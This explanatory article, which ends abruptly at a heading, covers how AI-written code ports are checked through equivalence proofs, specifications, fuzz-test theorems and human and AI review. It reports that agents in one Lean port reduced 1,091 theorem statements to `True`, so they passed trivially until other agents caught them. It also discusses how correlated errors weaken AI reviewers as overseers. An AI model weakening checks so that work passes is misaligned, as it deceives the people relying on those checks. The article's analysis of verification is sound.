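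The comparison somewhat favours R2C2. VERT had only 120 seconds for each of its two checks, while R2C2 ran for as long as it needed. Kim and colleagues also chose their abstractions and modelled library functions with these programs in mind. On other programs of the same size, R2C2 would probably prove fewer than 94% until someone extended it.

### What people still have to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says. For R2C2, it consists of:

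- Rocq's kernel and eight axioms from the libraries that R2C2 uses
- the definitions of behaviour and refinement
- the program that converts LLVM files into Rocq definitions
- the model of LLVM's intermediate language, including its model of memory
- the models of 29 built-in LLVM operations, 25 C library functions and 49 Rust library functions

The descriptions of Rust library functions are assumptions, since nobody proved them against the real library. If the description of `sort` were wrong, R2C2 could accept a wrong port. Applying the result to the binary also means trusting both compilers. R2C2 compiles with loop unrolling and some other optimisations switched off, so the code in the proof may differ from the code a team deploys.

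The AI that wrote the port and the AI that wrote the proof are not on the list. The agent that matches up the arguments should arguably be on it, because its choices become part of the statement that R2C2 proves. A person can check these choices in a few seconds per function.

Leroy gives a similar list for CompCert and considers the proof assistant the least worrying item on it. The most delicate question is whether the mathematical model of C agrees with the language standard and with what programmers expect. Leroy suggests that experts review the models by hand, which is feasible because the models are small. They made up 10% of CompCert's 42,000 lines, or about 4,200. Proof therefore still needs human reviewers, but they read models that apply to every program instead of reading each program.

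Heimdall, the tool that Dasu and colleagues used for their eBPF ports, has no small kernel to check its results, so its trusted base includes the whole symbolic execution engine and the equivalence checker.

Kim and colleagues also decided by hand whether to restrict the inputs for each of the 519 programs. They chose from a short menu of restrictions, such as requiring an integer to be nonzero, nonnegative or positive, a list to be nonempty, or a string to contain only digits. On an excluded input, R2C2 makes both programs return immediately without running the function, so they always agree.

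A badly chosen restriction could make the proof useless. If someone restricted `magnitude` to nonnegative numbers, a port that left out the negation and always returned `x` would pass with a valid proof. For a safety-critical port, each restriction needs a reason from outside the program, such as the range of a sensor, and someone has to consider what happens when the sensor breaks.

Like Heimdall's check, the proof doesn't cover timing.

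### From 13 lines to a million

QOI seems to be the largest C-to-Rust port with a published proof of this kind. Bun's original code has 535,496 lines, about 1,700 times as many as QOI's.

Speed might not be the obstacle to proving Bun's port correct. R2C2 got through QOI at about 16 lines an hour. At that rate, Bun would take one agent almost four years. It would take about three weeks with 64 agents working in parallel, as many as Sumner used for the port. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that proofs get no harder as programs grow.

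The larger obstacle is that a program like Bun runs several threads, interacts with networks and the operating system, and calls far more library functions than the 103 that R2C2 models. Someone would have to describe each of these correctly, and every description would enlarge the trusted base. R2C2 also handles one public function at a time. In a large program, functions share data structures, so the proof would need invariants that hold across the entire program. If the port organises its data differently from the original, there may be no obvious way to match the two.

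Some larger projects of 2026 show how much agents have improved at proofs, though none closes this gap. In the most impressive, one expert and many AI agents moved the core of the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, in about six weeks (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *CompCert4Lean*). The port has 391,963 lines, compared with 149,038 in the original. Companies have used CompCert to compile critical embedded software, so this is one of the few large ports with a direct link to safety-critical work.

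The agents proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list. Together, these proofs establish that the port is a correct compiler, given its own Lean definitions of C and of assembly code. Nobody has proved that the port behaves like the original, but audits and differential testing provide evidence that it does. The researchers compiled 18,807 programs with both versions and found that the intermediate code was identical after each of nine stages. They also planted faults in the port's compiler stages, and the comparison detected all of them.

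More worryingly, the audits found that 1,091 theorem statements had been reduced to the single word `True`. The project had built without errors after the agents translated the definitions and theorems, and reviewing agents found the problem by comparing the translation with the original. `True` can be proved in one step, so Lean would have accepted all 1,091 proofs. Reviewing and repairing the translation took eleven broad rounds and used about 59% of the project's tokens.

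Even then, two mistakes got through, and the agents found them only while trying to write the proofs. In one, a theorem had lost two of its assumptions, which made it false, and an agent constructed a counterexample. Attempting a proof usually exposes this kind of mistake, because a false statement can't be proved. But a statement that is too weak, like `True`, is easy to prove, so only a reader who compares it with the intended statement will notice the mistake.

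One remedy is to generate the statements by machine. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. A tool generated the condition that each translation had to meet, so nobody had to decide case by case what "correct" meant. AI models produced 97% of the verified translations without human help. People solved six extremely difficult ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would have taken people more than two and a half years of work. But a textbook's statements are much tidier than the code in a web browser or an engine controller, and Rocq and Lean were both designed for proofs.

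Agents can also prove equivalence when the new program works differently from the old one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster version of an existing program, along with a proof that the two are equivalent. They can replace the algorithm, and some of their proved versions reorder the computation or drop intermediate data structures. Writing a readable port requires the same freedom to restructure the program.

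For now, the realistic plan for a safety-critical port is to prove the most important part correct. In a car, the function that computes brake force from a few sensor readings may have a hundred lines, no memory allocation and no threads, so it falls between the 13-line programs and QOI. R2C2 can't model most of the surrounding code, which reads the sensors, handles interrupts and communicates with the rest of the car, so the team would still have to test that code.

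## Proofs against a written specification, and what they leave open

A proof that a port matches its original doesn't reveal bugs copied from the original, such as the three planted ones that Heimdall missed. Comparison also helps little when the port is meant to differ from the original by repairing a fault or adding a feature. In those cases, a developer can write down what the program must do and have an AI agent prove that the port does it.

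Such a specification usually has two parts. The precondition, Pre, describes the permitted inputs, and the postcondition, Post, describes what must be true of the result. A program P meets the specification if

∀x : Pre(x) ⟹ Post(x, P(x))

For the absolute-value function `magnitude`, the precondition might permit every 32-bit integer x. With r for the result, the postcondition might be

r ≥ 0 ∧ (r = x ∨ r = −x)

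where −x is the true mathematical value, with no size limit. For the lowest number, the release build of `x.abs()` returns a negative number, so it fails. The port that returns 7 fails too, since 7 is neither x nor −x. In fact, no function that returns a signed 32-bit integer can meet this specification, because the right answer doesn't fit. An agent would get stuck on exactly that input, and someone would have to change the result type or exclude the input. `unsigned_abs` passes.

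### Never crashing and being right

A much weaker specification requires only that the program never crash. Developers can use the same one for an image reader and a tax calculator without knowing what either program is for. But a `magnitude` function that always returns 0 also meets it. So does the release build of `x.abs()`, even though its negative result could keep a faulty motor running.

The property is still worth proving for a Rust port if a panic counts as a crash. Of the four Bun regressions that Sumner explains, such a proof would have caught the panic on files with an odd number of bytes but missed the damaged package names.

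Proving functional correctness, meaning that a program computes the right result, requires a full description of that result. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C. It has a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proofs meant little until experts had worked on the specification for years.

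### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The no-crash property has the advantage that developers have already written it down thousands of times, in their fuzz tests. A typical one looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one input after another and checks for crashes. The test contains no expected result, but it implies a specification that the program must finish normally whatever bytes it receives.

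Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. The researchers compiled each test and its library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and stated the expected outcome as a property of that program. Claude then wrote a proof of the property, and Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

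EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not cover them all. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries, and the article presents none of them as safety-critical.

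The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines. That is roughly 33 lines per instruction, and people are unlikely to want to read a proof that long.

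Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where a library needed a patch, the proof can apply only to the patched version, so it gives no assurance about products that contain an older copy.

Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, whereas R2C2 depends on two compilers being correct. It also lets one method handle both C and Rust. Because a failed assertion counts as a crash, a team could in principle write a test that runs the original and the port and asserts that their outputs are equal. Proving that this test never crashes would prove the two equivalent for every input under the size limit.

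In at least two cases, Anthropic and Theorem proved more than the absence of crashes. They proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the zlib format. They also had AI write a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. This is closer to a port, because the standard interpreter, CPython, is written in C. They used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, to prove that the interpreter follows CPython's rules for what each Python program means.

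Verus can't read C, so this proof depends on a written description of those rules. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

The comparison helps check the description because it uses the real CPython, but it tests only a sample of possible programs. If the description were wrong in a way that affected one random program in ten million, 1.7 million trials would have about a 16% chance of exposing the mistake, and the proof would not expose it.

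### From a modelled machine to a real one

The no-crash theorems apply to a mathematical model of a computer. In the model, the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. All the library code is in one file, whereas many real programs load libraries as they start. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The bug fixes carry over to those machines, but the proofs don't, because compiling for another processor produces a different program.

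Leip's own project, a collaboration between the companies Zellic and V12, addresses x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Its instruction set is much more complicated, and so is glibc, the standard C library most Linux programs use. The routine that glibc selected for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in the simpler library that Anthropic used has 14 instructions and four jumps. Even a simple C program on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code.

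The project began in mid-September 2026, and by 30 October the team had released a Lean proof that covers an x86 program from launch to exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It holds only if the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. Even then, the theorem does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

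Neither project covers programs with several threads. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) do so in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which presents a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Their model includes eight processor cores, interrupts, a disk that writes to memory on its own, and power failures at any moment. Using Claude Code, they proved that the compiled system keeps its internal data consistent under all these conditions. During this work, they found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it.

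xv6 is not safety-critical, but it relies on interrupts and direct access to hardware, as many controllers do, so it is a better guide to them than a file-reading library. It also indicates the effort involved, with 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the method. The two researchers designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

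### How a valid proof can mislead

Every proof so far is valid if the proof checker works. A valid proof can still give false confidence in a program, most simply because its specification is too weak. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of how well AI turns ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The input was a deliberate mistake: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The AI system translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number:

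```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any claim that assumes one does can be proved, even if its conclusion is false. The same can happen with a program. If the precondition in the formula ∀x : Pre(x) ⟹ Post(x, P(x)) excludes every input, every program meets the specification, including an empty one. A brake controller's specification could end up like this if one clause used metres per second and another used kilometres per hour for the same speed variable, and no value satisfied both.

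People can also overstate what a sound proof covers. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to formally verify the correctness of all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later clarified in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts.

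The model of the hardware or the program may be wrong. While proving xv6 correct, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal description of RISC-V adopted by the organisation behind the design. Models of programs are riskier when AI writes them. One model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, kept old votes in an election between servers, while the real code overwrites them. Tolmach and Klaus report that in the benchmark this example comes from, specifications by leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Proofs about compiled programs avoid errors in modelling the program because they don't need a separate model of it, but they still need models of the processor and the operating system.

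Sometimes the deployed system breaks an assumption that was reasonable when the proof was written. Suppose an infusion pump uses a library that has been proven not to crash when called from a single thread. If the pump's developers later call the library from two threads at once, the proof no longer applies, and their tools may not warn them. A team could guard against this by listing the proof's assumptions and checking them whenever the surrounding system changes.

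Finally, the specification may omit a property that matters. The main theorem about xv6 limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of several error messages, and nothing else. But the theorem doesn't require any output, so a system that froze as soon as someone switched it on would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running xv6 is enough to confirm that it responds. They have not proved that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't read another's data.

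For a brake controller, even a proof of progress would be too weak, because the answer has to arrive before a deadline d:

∀x : Pre(x) ⟹ time(P, x) ≤ d

Proving this requires a model of how long each instruction takes. On many processors, the time depends on which data are in fast memory, so a model that correctly predicts every result may not help predict the time.

### What the word "verified" covers

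Tolmach and Klaus wrote their article after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described asking Claude to restate a software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not show that the code is correct. If an AI reads a program and writes its own version in Lean, it may leave out an error path, and every proof about the Lean version will still succeed.

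Tolmach and Klaus would prefer a mechanical translation based on exact rules for the programming language. Differential testing of the model against the program takes less work and catches some mistakes, but it proves nothing. People also have to decide what to prove. For a queue that several threads share, they must settle whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their examples support it.

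In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to name the property they proved. Keles is optimistic about proofs in general but argues that outsiders have trouble checking them. Anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program, but a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and one mistake in a definition or a model can undo it. When proofs took years, peer review and the researchers' reputations gave outsiders some protection, though even the systems verified then had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than that kind of scrutiny can handle.

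Contrasting proofs with bug reports is a little unfair to proofs, because people deploy a port after tests that found no bugs, not because of a bug report. Outsiders have trouble checking those tests too, and some of the checks that Hassnain re-examined had compared nothing. Keles's advice to name the property would also improve claims about testing.

### Is a specification easier to check than the code?

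The usual reply to these worries is that a specification is much shorter than the code people would otherwise review. Leip argues that nobody has to read the proofs, and that the statements about each program are much smaller. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would prefer a proof to human review of AI-written code. But the choice between a proof and a review depends on whether the specification is easier to read than the code. The length of the proof doesn't matter, since a machine checks it.

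For the no-crash property, one short statement covers all 239 fuzz tests. The model of the processor and operating system is longer, but every proof shares it. A specification can also be short when a right answer is easier to recognise than to compute. For example, a sorting program must return its input in ascending order, however long the program is, and a compression program must allow the user to recover the original data exactly.

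It fails when the program consists mostly of individual decisions. If an infusion pump has a different dose limit for each drug and age group, a complete specification must list every limit and may be about as long as the code. Keles adds that user-facing software, such as a screen layout, often has no exact definition of correctness.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of compiled ARM code that uses the main library of the messaging service Signal. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for ARM instructions. These specifications and rules are 0.4% of the length of the proof, but about four times as long as xv6. Other projects could reuse the part that describes the processor.

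Those 26,000 lines don't cover the whole library, either. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers verified a small command-line program that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages, but they left out key generation.

An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and the agents that wrote the proofs had to work from the approved version. They therefore couldn't weaken the specifications, but the approved ones could still have been wrong. To check them, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each one violated a security theorem, so the specifications were strong enough to exclude at least those two bugs.

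AI reviewers can help check an AI-written specification, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them alone. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% also had the intended meaning. In another study, AI-written specifications for Verus accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new enthusiasm for proofs partly to people no longer fully understanding the programs their agents write. For the same reason, people may struggle to state what such a program should do.

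Engineers can find some mistakes in a specification without reading it closely. A solver can check whether any input satisfies the precondition, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5. A tester can plant faults in the program and check whether the faulty versions still satisfy the specification.

With a port, the developer can also run the original and see whether its results meet the specification. Each failure points to a mistake in one or the other. If the original is mostly right, the specification can even be limited to the intended changes. Let D be the set of inputs on which the port should differ. The theorem to prove is then

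∀x : (x ∉ D ⟹ port(x) = original(x)) ∧ (x ∈ D ⟹ Post(x, port(x)))

For a port of `magnitude` that uses `unsigned_abs`, D contains only −2,147,483,648, and Post requires the result 2,147,483,648. A reviewer can check both at a glance. Bun's port fixed 128 bugs, so its D would need many more entries, but the list would still be far shorter than half a million lines of code. Any fault that nobody has listed stays in the port.

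The best judge of such a list for a brake controller is an engineer who understands brakes, but few brake engineers can read Lean or Rocq. It would probably help to show them concrete cases as well as formulas. For example, a case could give the range of braking force that the specification allows at a particular speed and pedal position when a wheel sensor has failed. An engineer who might overlook a missing condition in a formula might immediately notice that one end of that range is zero.

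## What human and AI reviewers catch

When a team can't prove a port correct and doesn't trust its tests, it traditionally has someone read the code. Reviewers miss faults, as test suites do, and researchers have been measuring how many since the 1970s.

### How much people find, and how fast

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. In an inspection, about four people study the code separately, then go through it together at roughly 100 lines an hour. In *Advances in Software Inspections* (1986), Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the errors in one insurance company's program and 93% in a program at IBM. These percentages are probably too high, because the total number of errors includes only those that somebody eventually found.

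In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that people who reviewed code alone, at 200 lines an hour or fewer, caught more than half of its defects. These reviewers were programmers on a training course checking their own small programs, which they presumably knew much better than a reviewer would know a port. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells a review tool, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco that advised reviewers to read 200 to 400 lines at a sitting and stay below 500 lines an hour. These studies mostly covered business software and course exercises, not safety-critical systems.

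The port of Bun is about a million lines long, which would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours to review at 200 to 400 lines an hour. Sumner estimated that writing the port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or perhaps 5,500 hours, so reading it carefully could take almost as long as writing it. A reviewer who also read the original's 535,496 lines would need 3,800 to 7,700 hours. Four people inspecting the port together at Fagan's pace would need a combined 40,000 hours, not counting preparation. At their fastest, the agents wrote code in one minute that would take a reviewer three to six hours to read.

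In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. The median developer spent about three hours a week reviewing code. At that pace, one person would need 16 to 32 years to read a million lines.

Even if a safety-critical project hired enough reviewers to read all the code, they would miss some faults. If a port has 40 faults and a careful reader finds 60% of them, 16 remain.

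### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software, which is not safety-critical. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. Ten months later, they had roughly done so. The total number of changes had tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half.

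| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number that this reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled.

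Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. This measure misses some problems, though, because a revert only happens if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. For example, the port of Bun was a single pull request that nobody reverted, but it had at least 19 regressions, which the developers fixed one by one.

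He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier number while changes rose to 1.8 times, so the share of changes reverted fell even though there were more bad changes to undo. The total matters more for a safety-critical system, because each fault is another chance of an accident. They also checked whether developers were unusually likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and found no sign of it. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since neither measure captures undiscovered defects, incidents or code that is becoming harder to maintain.

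In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani quotes an industry report in which incidents per pull request more than tripled and the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. Osmani warns that the figures come from companies that sell tools in this market.

It isn't clear whether people are becoming more or less careful with AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of AI agents' pull requests with no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. The paper contrasts this with another study, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

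AI comments can also change what a person looks at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those with the AI review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more low-severity problems than the others did, but not more high-severity ones, and they didn't save any time.

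### Adversarial review in the port of Bun

Because there were too few human reviewers, Sumner had Claude review the code it wrote. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections, a process Sumner calls adversarial review. Each reviewer worked in a separate context window, without the conversation or reasoning behind the code. It received only the diff (the changed lines) and instructions to assume the code was wrong and work out why. Sumner thinks that Claude, like a human author, is biased towards accepting its own work.

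One fault that the reviewers caught was in the code that closes the pipes carrying another program's output. In shortened form:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`, a value with its own piece of memory. Rust frees that memory automatically when the block ends. The pipe itself belongs to libuv, a C library that handles input and output, and libuv doesn't close it immediately:

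1. `close` passes the pipe's address to libuv, which schedules the work and returns.
2. The block ends, and Rust frees the pipe's memory.
3. A moment later, libuv uses the address to finish closing the pipe, although that memory may now contain something else.
4. libuv calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory a second time.

The last two steps are undefined behaviour. The compiler accepted the code because it can't detect that a C library has kept the address. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory, so only `on_pipe_close` frees it. An equivalent line in Zig would have been correct because Zig never frees memory automatically. A test could easily have missed the fault too, since freed memory often keeps its contents briefly.

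A reviewer who sees only the diff can find this fault, because it takes knowledge of Rust and libuv but not of the original program. The crash on files with an odd number of bytes is harder to find that way, because the Rust line looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows that the Zig version ignored the last byte. A port therefore also needs review against the original code. In the trial on three files, Sumner had the reviewers compare each Rust file with its Zig original.

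Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers caught or how many of their objections were wrong, so the method's detection rate is unknown. At least 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. One was a limit set to 64 instead of 2,048, even though a comment beside it called the number a "stand-in". Sumner read some of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. This takes far less time than reading a million lines, but someone would have to plant faults and count how many the agents find to measure their error rate.

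### The audit of Bun's unsafe code

A week after the merge and three months before the first stable release, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port's unsafe code, which counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. The audit sorted them into 15 patterns, measuring the four largest block by block and estimating the rest. For the measured patterns, two classifiers worked independently, and an adjudicator settled disagreements by checking the code. Two-thirds of the blocks came from performance tricks, patterns carried over from Zig, or calls to libraries written in other languages. The audit estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 blocks with safe code, leaving around 4,000.

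More urgently, it listed safe functions that were unsound, meaning that ordinary safe code could call them and cause undefined behaviour. Here is a simple example of such a function (not one of Bun's):

```rust
pub fn first(list: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(0) }
}
```

The function returns the first item of a list without checking that there is one. If a caller passes an empty list, the function reads memory that doesn't belong to the list. The function's signature doesn't show that the list must not be empty, and the compiler accepts both the function and the call. Such functions are worse than ones marked `unsafe`, because a reviewer who searches the calling code for that word will find nothing.

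For each fault, Bun's audit gives a sequence of calls said to trigger it, which a developer can run to check whether the fault is real. Repairing the flagged functions was the first of eight planned steps. The standard for a repair was strict enough to rule out adding a debug assertion, since release builds leave it out.

By July the total had barely changed. Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines. More than three-quarters of the blocks were a single line. Sumner expected the total to fall as the developers moved away from Zig's patterns. The developers had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and were running a growing part of the code in Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour in Rust. But Sumner doesn't say what happened to the functions on the audit's list.

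For a safety-critical port, a person could realistically read all the unsafe code, which is where the port has given up the compiler's protection. At the usual speed, 27,000 lines would take 68 to 135 hours. The reviewer would also have to read some safe code, because whether `first` is dangerous depends on who can call it.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can find faults that other methods miss. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to review projects that fuzzers had been testing for years, and it found serious security holes, some decades old. It found them by reading the code, for instance by looking at a past fix and searching for similar bugs that nobody had fixed.

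A model that finds some faults may still miss most of them. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) tested Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known security holes. With good instructions and tools, the model found at most 28.5% of them, raised many false alarms and gave inconsistent results. Walker's company sells a competing product, and newer models probably do better.

Most regressions in a port are logic bugs, in which the program breaks its own implicit rules without crashing. Automatic tools rarely detect them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, including known historical ones. The simplest methods worked best, so a more elaborate review process doesn't necessarily catch more. A reviewer of a port can also check a suspected logic bug against the original program.

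False alarms limit how useful a reviewer is. Suppose that 100 of a port's 10,000 functions are faulty, and that an AI reviewer flags 30% of the faulty functions and 5% of the sound ones. It would raise 30 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 94% of the alarms a person investigated would be false. If a second round of agents dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones, 27 correct and about 50 false alarms remain. This shorter list is much better for a human reviewer, although it omits three real faults that the first round caught.

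*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes how the Claude Code team reviews code. Agents look for bugs in every change, other agents vote on each finding, and the change's author sees only the findings that survive the vote. A classifier determines how much human approval the change needs. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

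More rounds of review don't necessarily improve the result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one change that went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code the change hadn't touched. Anthropic's team also says nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. That may be acceptable for a coding tool, but after an accident with an infusion pump, investigators will expect somebody to explain how its software works.

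### Reviewers who miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 4%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 20% only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of faults that both miss |
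|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated) | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% (identical) | 20% |

Reviewers can miss the same faults even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose a port has 1,000 faults. Each reviewer misses 5% of the 800 easy ones and 80% of the 200 hard ones. A reviewer then misses 40 easy faults and 160 hard ones, or 20% overall. Two reviewers working separately both miss two easy faults and 128 hard ones. That makes 130, instead of the 40 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. A third similar reviewer would reduce this to about 102, while multiplication would give eight. Eckhardt and Lee gave the general form of this argument in 1985, for separately written programs that fail on the same inputs.

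The overlap can also mislead a team about how many faults are left. A standard method in inspection research borrows from the way biologists count fish:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

In the example, each reviewer finds 800 faults and they have 730 in common, so the estimated total is 800 × 800 ÷ 730, or about 877. Together they have found 870, so the team would believe that about seven faults remain when there are 130.

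The 27-version experiment from the earlier discussion of majority voting is evidence that this happens in practice (Knight and Leveson, 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*). Students at two universities separately wrote programs from one specification for a simulated anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

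Several students independently made the same mistakes in the difficult parts. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, and reviewers may behave differently, but if several programmers overlook a subtlety, several reviewers seem likely to miss it too.

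Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Neither study measured code review, but the second warns about using models to check one another.

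Every reviewer in the port of Bun was Claude. The reviewers had separate context windows, so they did not inherit the author's reasoning, but they had the same training. Claude still caught the fault in the pipe code that Claude had written. In the port of the CompCert compiler, reviewing agents also found 1,091 theorems that other agents had reduced to `True`. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues was therefore too pessimistic in worrying that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

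Using a different model for a second review seems to help. The developer paddo had another model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. This evidence comes from one developer's log, the changes may have been unusually difficult, and paddo didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude. The log also doesn't show how many bugs both models missed.

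Reviewers can also miss the same mistake because they have the same instructions. Suppose a porting guide wrongly tells agents to translate Zig's `assert` as `debug_assert!`. The author follows the guide, both reviewers confirm this, and nobody notices the error. Bun's reviewers did check for compliance with the porting guide, so a mistake in the guide could have spread this way. Having one agent translate the trial files without following the rules was a sensible precaution.

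Human review isn't automatically independent either. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues examined, the developer who started the agent was the only person to review 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for pull requests written by people was 21.5%. A developer who misunderstands what to build when instructing an agent may bring the same misunderstanding to the review. This is partly why safety standards call for some independence between authors and checkers.

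### Checks that fail in different ways

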